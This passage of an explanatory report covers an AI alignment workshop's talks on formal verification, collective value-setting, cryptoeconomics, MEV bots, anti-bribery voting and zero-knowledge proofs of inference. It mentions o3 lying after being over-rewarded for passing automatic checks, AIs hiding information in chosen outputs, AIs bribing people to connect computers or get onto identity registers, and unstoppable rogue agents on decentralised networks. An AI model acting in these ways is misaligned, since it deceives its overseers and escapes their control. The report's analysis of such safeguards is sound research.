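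The abstract also raises, without answering, the questions of how reinforcement learning fails to ensure alignment and whether people could solve the problem by fixing the "context" around AI, for example by reforming society. The analogy to internet layers is helpful up to a point. Those layers fit together because engineers agreed on exact formats for passing data between them, but nobody has a comparable format for passing an ethical goal to a machine.

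### The Open Agency Architecture

Deger Turan spoke about the Open Agency Architecture, a plan that would need such a format. David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by "davidad" online, originated the plan, in which people would release only the checked outputs of a powerful AI and never the AI itself.

Suppose a city wants software to operate the gates of a reservoir (an invented example). Experts build a formal model of the relevant part of the world, including the rainfall, the dam and the river below it. People then write a specification that the water must never reach the top of the dam and the river must never run dry. A powerful AI, cut off from the outside world, looks for a gate controller and a proof that it meets the specification within the model. A simple program checks the proof and rejects it if it is false, so nobody has to trust the AI. The city then installs only the controller.

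Turan's version was far larger. The abstract calls for a "massive and wide ranging" modelling effort that feeds into a single model of the world. Turan planned to begin with smaller tools for particular fields, which institutions could use right away to make decisions, and to improve the architecture with feedback from academics and other experts in several countries.

The plan could fail at any step. A proof covers only the model, so if the modellers forgot about earthquakes, an earthquake can still make the controller fail. Such gaps are likely to be much worse in a model of a society than in a model of a dam. The specification may omit something people care about, such as the fish. In his lecture, Aaronson called this kind of difficulty the heart of the problem with formal proofs, since "the AI not killing humans" is very hard to express in mathematics. If many controllers pass the check,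 the AI might also pick one that suits its own purposes. The architecture also doesn't protect against a developer who chooses not to use it.

By 2026 Dalrymple had given up on solving the last of these problems through worldwide coordination. Until that year he directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA. The architecture assumed that countries would cooperate to make everyone use AI safely. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he thinks China's drive to overcome its chip shortage has ended hope of such cooperation, but he still considers agreements against misuse possible.

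The engineering continues under Nora Ammann, with usable tools due by the end of 2027. Dalrymple would specify problems so tightly, with as many as fifty tiebreakers, that only one answer is correct, to keep an AI from hiding anything in its choice of answer. He now expects rogue AIs to appear alongside many well-behaved ones. He wants the well-behaved AIs to use the tools to prove things to each other and form a defensive coalition.

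Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of doom has fallen from between 70% and 80% in 2022 to under 5%. He believes that training on human writing gives models a slight lean toward good, and that the right further training can strengthen it. He also believes that, from 2025, new models began to answer his questions about wisdom well. Formal proofs have little to do with the change in his estimate, and he calls his evidence "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer" it. The episode's introduction, written by the AI model Fable 5, raises the possibility that a model might sound wise only because it reflects what wise-sounding people approve of.

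Dalrymple also called OpenAI's o3 model "a pathological liar" and blamed training that over-rewarded it for passing automatic checks. If that is right, Aaronson's prediction has held up fairly well, since people caught an AI lying long before any AI could take over.

### Starting with people

In his interview with Bankless, Turan argued that people must align with one another before they can align AI. Chapter titles such as "Epistemic Security" and "Scalable Coordination" suggest that he also wanted AI to help people reach agreement. His argument fits the Open Agency Architecture well, because a city can't write a specification for its reservoir until its residents agree on how the river should be used.

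Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang spoke for the Collective Intelligence Project, which worked on how groups could make such decisions. According to an essay by Seed Club Ventures, they discussed ways of making decisions about AI that would lead to the best outcomes, but the essay describes no particular method. Aaronson had given Filan a political reason for involving the public. He was afraid of anyone deciding alone what AI should value, and expected people to reject decisions by a secretive elite. Filan pointed out that democratic control would be very hard if openness let everyone build the equivalent of a nuclear weapon.

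Ellie Hain and Joe Edelman described a more optimistic future that depended on aligning AI with human values. Edelman's later work extends the idea to institutions. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a research programme to align AI, and the institutions around it, with "what people actually value". Edelman discussed the accompanying paper, whose title includes the phrase "thick models of value", in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*. A thick model presumably records more than which of two options someone prefers. The approach addresses a weakness in Turan's argument, because people could agree on a goal and still have institutions that reward something else.

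Huang's proposal, presented on 7 May, had the most data of any that started with people. The philosopher John Rawls suggested that people would choose fair rules for a society if they didn't know their own place in it, a condition he called the "veil of ignorance". Huang and colleagues tested this idea on rules for an AI assistant in five studies with 2,508 participants. Some participants chose a principle for the assistant without knowing their position in a group, and others chose with that knowledge. Participants had a real stake in their choices, and two of the studies were preregistered.

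Participants behind the veil more consistently chose to have the assistant prioritize the worst-off. They also mentioned fairness more often without prompting, and neither their politics nor their attitudes to risk adequately explained the choice. In a later round, participants learned how the assistant would affect them and had a selfish reason to switch. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to stand by their choice. The results held whether participants read a description of the situation or played an immersive game.

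The abstract gives no effect sizes and calls the evidence on lasting choices "initial". Everyone in the studies could see who was worst off, which made the problem easier than many real disputes. Disputes about privacy or military AI, for example, may have no clear worst-off person. Someone also still has to draw up the list of principles before anyone can choose from it.

### Is alignment a human problem?

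Seed Club Ventures concluded that alignment was "largely a human alignment problem" and that people needed to align their own incentives first. This could mean that people must agree on what AI should do, or that they must stop racing each other to build it. Soares accepted much of the second interpretation, so he wanted governments to halt progress toward AGI. But he valued a halt because the technical problem would remain even if people stopped racing.

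According to Soares, even if everyone on Earth wanted a superintelligence to do one harmless thing and nobody was in a hurry, engineers still wouldn't know how to make it want that thing, because training would leave it with odd goals of its own. Huang's participants could choose a principle for an assistant, but their choice couldn't make a superintelligence follow it. The organisers' word "largely" is therefore right only if the technical work turns out to be the easier part, as Dalrymple now seems to believe.

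Watermarking is the strongest example in the organisers' favour. Aaronson had worked out the mathematics by the autumn of 2022, and an OpenAI engineer soon had a prototype running. Anthropic's version came four years later, after a European law required it, and commercial incentives explain much of the delay. But Aaronson could analyse his watermark without understanding the model, because it is only a wrapper, while the problem Soares raises concerns what happens inside the model.

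## Cryptography, governance and identity

In June 2016 an attacker drained a large share of the money in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on Ethereum. A rule in the code let members split off with their share, and the attacker used it in a way the developers hadn't intended. Weeks later Buterin published *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, the essay that Flashbots quoted at the top of the 7 May agenda. Cryptoeconomics uses cryptography and financial incentives to keep strangers honest in a shared system. Buterin compared The DAO's flaw to an AI that is told to cure cancer and kills everyone because that is the most reliable method. If its makers rule out killing, it might freeze everyone instead.

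Buterin thought some of crypto's remedies would also work for AI. The DAO's rules delayed every action, which gave people time to plan a rescue. Programmers can't prove in general that a program is honest, but they can prove that it is unable to take a certain action in less than seven days. He also recommended having separate teams build the same component, so that one team's mistake doesn't end up in every version.

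He admitted that the two problems differ in scale. AI safety, he said, is about agents with an IQ of 150 controlling agents with an IQ of 6,000, while in cryptoeconomics agents with an IQ of 5 control agents with an IQ of 150. The DAO's rescue points to another difference. That July, most of Ethereum's users agreed to change the blockchain itself and return the money. People could tolerate the rigid rules because they could override them, and a superintelligence might not leave them that option.

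### Commitments and who profits from them

Xinyuan Sun's talk at the workshop was about a more specific tool. Sun's slides, *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices*, use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do badly because neither can trust the other. The payoffs in the table fit Sun's totals, and Kim's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Don cooperates | Don defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
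| **Kim defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Don does, Kim gets one more point by defecting, and Don is in the same position. So both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2.

Suppose Kim has a box that carries out any instruction faithfully, and everyone knows this. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs as written, can serve as this box. Kim tells it to cooperate if Don cooperates and to defect otherwise. Don now gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so he cooperates.

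AI agents might also reach such a bargain by reading each other's source code. In their agenda notes, the workshop's hosts wondered whether commitments about actions would work better, since an agent could make them without revealing everything inside it.

Sun's main point was that the box creates a new problem. If the contract can also handle payments, Kim can instruct it to cooperate only if Don cooperates and hands over one point. Don ends up with 1, the same as if both had defected, and Kim gets 3. If Don can use the box too, both want to set the terms. Setting them is worth 3 and accepting them is worth 1, so each will bid up to 2 to set them. The winner pays 2 and keeps 1, the loser has 1, and whoever runs the box takes the entire gain from cooperation, so Sun concluded in the slides that "the box is useless."

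A blockchain is also slow. Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds, and a commitment isn't public until it is in a block. Sun argued that clever agents will play profitable games between blocks, when no commitment can bind them. The slides give four possible responses: slow the agents down, speed the commitments up, find a way to coordinate that has no speed limit, or reduce the number of profitable games. Sun favoured using privacy to do the last, since agents can't exploit orders that are hidden from them.

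In a later Flashbots project, *FRP-38*, researchers gave language-model agents commitment devices and had them play games with one another. Agents running on GPT-3 and Claude rejected proposed contracts comparatively often, and commitment devices cannot help agents that refuse to use them.

### Trading bots as misaligned AI

MEV comes from games played before transactions are final. In an invented example that ignores fees, an automatic exchange holds 100 ether and 200,000 digital dollars, and sets its price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. A trader who spends $10,000 there should receive 4.76 ether. But a bot sees the order before it is final and pays to have its own $10,000 purchase go first, which raises the price, so the trader gets only 4.33 ether, 9% less. The bot then sells its 4.76 ether back for about $10,950, making about $950 in one block.

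Sun noted that traders could avoid much of this by trading with each other first and taking only the remainder to the exchange. But this would require them to coordinate within the block time, which they have no way to do.

Phil Daian had studied these bots for years, and an early one that he and his colleagues ran made about $1 million a year. His abstract for 7 May describes the MEV market as a "synthetic consciousness" of unaligned and often robotic actors, whose separate incentives push them toward a common outcome. His slide deck *MEV for AI people* follows the abstract closely but doesn't mention Zuzalu. In it, he wrote that blockchains are autonomous enough to count as AIs themselves. He recommended them to alignment researchers as a sandbox. The bots on Ethereum are already trying to rob one another of real money, whereas most laboratory tests of incentives use toy agents.

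The sandbox seems useful for studying how automated agents behave when they compete. Sun went further and called MEV games "exactly same as the AI alignment/coordination game". The comparison holds only if alignment means coordination, which is how the slides define it. A MEV bot does what its owner wants and can be turned off by its owner, so studying such bots would do little to solve the problem that worried Soares. Daian himself called aligned incentives "necessary but not sufficient".

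The hosts have continued to work on the subject. In July 2026 Flashbots held an event in San Francisco called Agentic MEV.wtf, which included a session on agents. Two days earlier, Daian spoke about privacy at a separate gathering on anonymity.

### Bribes that nobody can verify

Barry Whitehat of the Ethereum Foundation was concerned with people who might take an AI's side for money. According to his abstract, cryptographers could prevent such bribery by making it impossible for people to prove that they did what they were paid to do. Bribers have little reason to pay if they can't check that the person did as agreed. Secret ballots discourage vote buying in the same way.

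Whitehat's reading list included *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (MACI), a design for voting on a blockchain. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team that maintains the resulting software, credits the proposal to Buterin in *Welcome to MACI*. PSE explains that votes on an ordinary blockchain are easy to buy because a briber can look up how each account voted.

Suppose members of a research body are voting on whether to give an AI more computing power, and the AI offers one member $1,000 to vote yes. Each member signs votes with a private key and encrypts them so that only an operator can read them. Members can also send an encrypted message that replaces their key, after which the operator ignores anything they sign with the old one. When voting ends, the operator publishes the result and a zero-knowledge proof that the count followed the rules.

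Alice can show the AI a signed yes vote. But she can't prove that she hadn't already changed her key, which would invalidate that vote and let her vote no. She could sell the key itself, but anyone holding it can take the deposit that each member puts down.

The scheme assumes an honest operator. A dishonest one can't censor votes or falsify the count, but can tell the briber how everyone voted. The scheme also assumes a register in which every key belongs to a different real person who controls it personally. Commenters on the proposal pointed out that the first person to vote can prove that no key change came earlier, and that a briber who knows that one of two voters kept the bargain can pay each of them half. One suggested fix was to have everyone's software change keys the moment voting opens. Another commenter suggested that a briber could install cameras over voters' shoulders. The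 reply was that stopping purely online bribery would already achieve most of the benefit.

Chips that can prove to an outsider which program they are running pose a harder problem. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) describes a wallet on such a chip that votes as the briber instructs and proves that it will do nothing else. This works whatever identity checks the voting system uses. A cartel of these wallets could hide its size until it had enough votes to win. The attack had practical obstacles in 2018, including the need for a licence from Intel, but the post predicted that other manufacturers' chips would make it possible too.

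Even without such chips, Whitehat's word "impossible" is too strong. The method hides votes, but many acts an AI might pay for have visible results. If an AI bribes a technician to connect a computer to the internet, it can check at once whether the computer is connected.

Rune Christensen of MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency, and Scott Moore of Gitcoin had both worked with DAOs, organisations whose members vote on decisions through blockchain software, usually with one vote per token. The only account of what they said at the summit is a sentence by Seed Club Ventures, which reports that crypto's "superpower might be in coordinating value-flows" and that both stressed open-source AI. On that reading, the lesson from DAOs is about directing money where a group wants it, for example to safety research that no company would fund alone.

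That is more modest than the organisers' hope that crypto's methods of shared governance could help align AI. In a token vote, the rich have the most say, and Hacking Distributed reported that turnout in such votes was extremely low. Small holders who think their vote won't matter are also the cheapest to bribe.

### Proving which model ran

The summit's technical track concerned a more limited kind of accountability. A customer who pays for answers from a large model can't easily tell whether a cheaper one produced them. With zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML), the company can prove which model it used without revealing the weights. A toy model that multiplies its input by 3 and adds 2, with both weights kept secret, is enough to show the steps.

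1. The company commits to the model by publishing a short fingerprint of the two weights. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights, or find other weights that match it.
2. A customer sends the number 5. The company runs the model and returns 17.
3. The company also sends a proof that it knows two numbers which match the fingerprint and turn 5 into 17.
4. The customer checks the proof, which requires neither the weights nor any trust in the company.

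If the company had secretly switched to weights of 3 and 1, the answer would have been 16, and the company couldn't have produced a valid proof against the published fingerprint. As *zkComposer* (2026) notes, users could rerun the model themselves if the company released its weights, so the technique is most useful when a company keeps them secret.

Daniel Kang had applied the idea to Twitter a few weeks before his talk. The company had published the code that ranks posts but not the weights of the model it uses. Weiss (2023) reported in Fortune, in *These researchers are terrified of A.I.*, that Kang had built a zero-knowledge proof for checking the ranking. Kang planned to present this at the workshop as a case study, and he wrote in his abstract that the same technology could be used to audit OpenAI. He told Weiss that people would want similar records from medical models, just as patients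 can now request hospital records when their care goes wrong.

A valid proof would show auditors only that Twitter ran the model it had committed to, although Kang also said they could tell "with certainty" that Twitter "did the right thing". The proof would be just as valid if the model buried good journalism, favoured the owner's posts, deceived users or had a backdoor from training. Kang acknowledged in the same interview that zero-knowledge proofs were no panacea.

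Seed Club Ventures gave a different example, a hospital that uses zkML to predict illness while keeping patients' data private. This works if the hospital runs the model itself and wants to prove the result to someone else, such as an insurer. If it sends the records to an outside company to run the model, that company sees them, because a zero-knowledge proof hides data from whoever checks the proof but not from whoever runs the model.

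### What the proofs cost now

In 2023 such proofs could handle only small models. ZKProof, a group that works on standards for them, summarised a talk in Barcelona in which Kang put the limit at image classifiers, Twitter's recommender and small language models like GPT-2. Proving takes a lot of computation because the prover has to account for every intermediate step. For a 32-billion-weight model reading about 16,000 tokens, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) puts this at about 600 billion numbers. The table combines Solberg's figures with those from *ZKTorch* (2025) and a survey, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times show only the general trend.

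| System | Year | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | 2021 | VGG-16, an image classifier (15 million weights) | 88.3 seconds per image |
| zkLLM | 2024 | A language model (13 billion) | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| ZKTorch | 2025 | GPT-2 (117 million) | 599 seconds |
| zkPyTorch | 2025 | Llama-3 (8 billion) | 150 seconds per token |
| Sable | 2026 | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
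| FlashProve | 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion) | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |

ZKTorch's developers also ran Kang's earlier ZKML system on the same machine, so the two can be compared fairly. ZKML took 3,601 seconds for GPT-2, six times as long as ZKTorch.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, put FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. A bank could afford either system for an occasional disputed decision, but both are too expensive to use for every chatbot reply.

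The two systems also prove different things. Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choices between words and where the model stopped. But its proofs leak a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so it suits models that are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete.

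Using the proofs also reduces accuracy. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic whose results vary slightly with the hardware, but a proof needs exact whole numbers. Sable therefore proves the computations of a whole-number version of Qwen2.5, which picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A company that wanted to use the proofs would have to serve its customers that version.

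Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which introduced FlashProve, suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. That would connect zkML to the moratorium on the workshop's agenda. But the proofs cover only what a developer runs on computers it declares, and the obvious way to break a moratorium is to train a model on other computers.

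### Real people and real photographs

The other half of Kang's talk was about authenticating people and media. His plan combined zero-knowledge proofs with "attested sensors", such as a camera that signs each photograph with a secret key on capture. A newspaper could then prove that a published picture is a crop of a signed original without revealing the rest. The proof can't show that the scene was genuine, since someone could have pointed the camera at a screen. Kang hoped that open standards would spare people from relying on particular hardware makers, but the plan would still depend on manufacturers building cameras that keep their keys secret.

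Seed Club Ventures reported that people at the summit widely discussed a related idea, a blockchain register that records the origin of AI-generated content. The organisers thought this could reduce deception. It would help honest publishers, but someone making a deepfake to swing an election has no reason to register it. Kang's approach avoids this problem because people who make genuine pictures have a reason to prove where their pictures came from.

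Proof of personhood is meant to show that an account belongs to a person who has no other account. The best-known attempt in 2023 was Worldcoin, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. One of its developers was on the summit's zkML panel. A device scans a person's iris, and if the iris is not already registered, the system adds that person's key to a register. The holder can later prove to a website that their key is on the register without revealing which one it is.

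Such a proof shows that somebody once stood in front of the scanner, but not who is using the key today. People can rent out their keys, and an AI agent can post through a willing human's account. Whitehat's scheme has the same weakness because it needs a register of unique people before it can stop anyone from bribing them, and an AI with money could first buy its way onto the register.

### An agent with no off switch

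In a talk titled "Engineering CthulhuGPT", with a subtitle about Armageddon, Elad Verbin told the builders at the summit that their own work might be dangerous. Verbin is lead scientist at the investment firm Lunar Ventures, and he named the talk after H. P. Lovecraft's sea monster. By the organisers' account, he argued that progress in decentralised cloud computing will be critical in allowing unstoppable agents to cause havoc online. A company can turn off an AI that runs on its own servers, or a court can order it to, but no single owner can turn off an AI that runs on a network maintained by thousands of strangers.

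The organisers' essay called the talk "quite a wake-up call". Yet it also recommends distributed inference (running a model across many machines in a decentralised network) for its "robustness and redundancy", and those properties would make a rogue agent hard to stop. Daian had a similar problem, since he planned to argue that privacy and decentralisation were "the key to an aligned future".

Verbin's warning depends on the network being able to run a capable model at a reasonable price, but the model need not be superintelligent. A proof system like Sable makes that a little easier by letting strangers who rent out computers show that they did the work honestly. Verbin's argument is strongest as design advice, because a network's builders can decide early whether anyone should be able to stop a program on it, and they will find it much harder to add that power later.

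### Consciousness and knowledge

A few speakers took up the older question of what separates people from machines. In his abstract, Mike Johnson compares the present understanding of consciousness to alchemy. Alchemists knew many reactions but had no theory of elements to explain them, and Johnson wanted the equivalent of chemistry for experience. With such a science, researchers could presumably tell which physical systems have experiences, and of what kind. His title also mentions the limits of the utility function, the score that economists and AI researchers use to represent how much an agent wants each outcome. If such a score leaves out something essential about people, an AI that maximised it for them could still make their lives worse. Johnson promises implications for alignment but doesn't state them in the abstract.

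If AGI could never be conscious, as Hareesh claimed, people probably couldn't wrong it by switching it off, though Hareesh isn't recorded as raising that question. The claim has little bearing on how dangerous AGI would be.

Tarun Chitra proposed borrowing a definition of knowledge from cryptography. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what it takes to know something, but cryptographers needed an exact definition to say that a proof reveals "zero knowledge". Under their standard definition, a machine knows a secret if an efficient program could extract the secret by questioning the machine repeatedly and rewinding it between questions. Chitra planned to ask whether this definition could apply to language models, and how one model might show another that it knows something.

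The definition works well for passwords, where there is one right answer and a guess will almost certainly fail. It is less clear what to extract from a model that says the Earth is round in one conversation and flat in another, given a different prompt. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked whether GPT-4 truly knows that the Earth is round. They formalised several philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models, surveyed 100 philosophers, and found that AI researchers use the term inconsistently.

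Broersen (2025) argues in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that chatbots don't base what they say on the knowledge people attribute to them, and that more data and training won't change this. Chitra's borrowed definition can't settle whether Broersen is right, because any fact that a clever enough questioner could get out of a model counts as knowledge under it, including facts the model never acts on.
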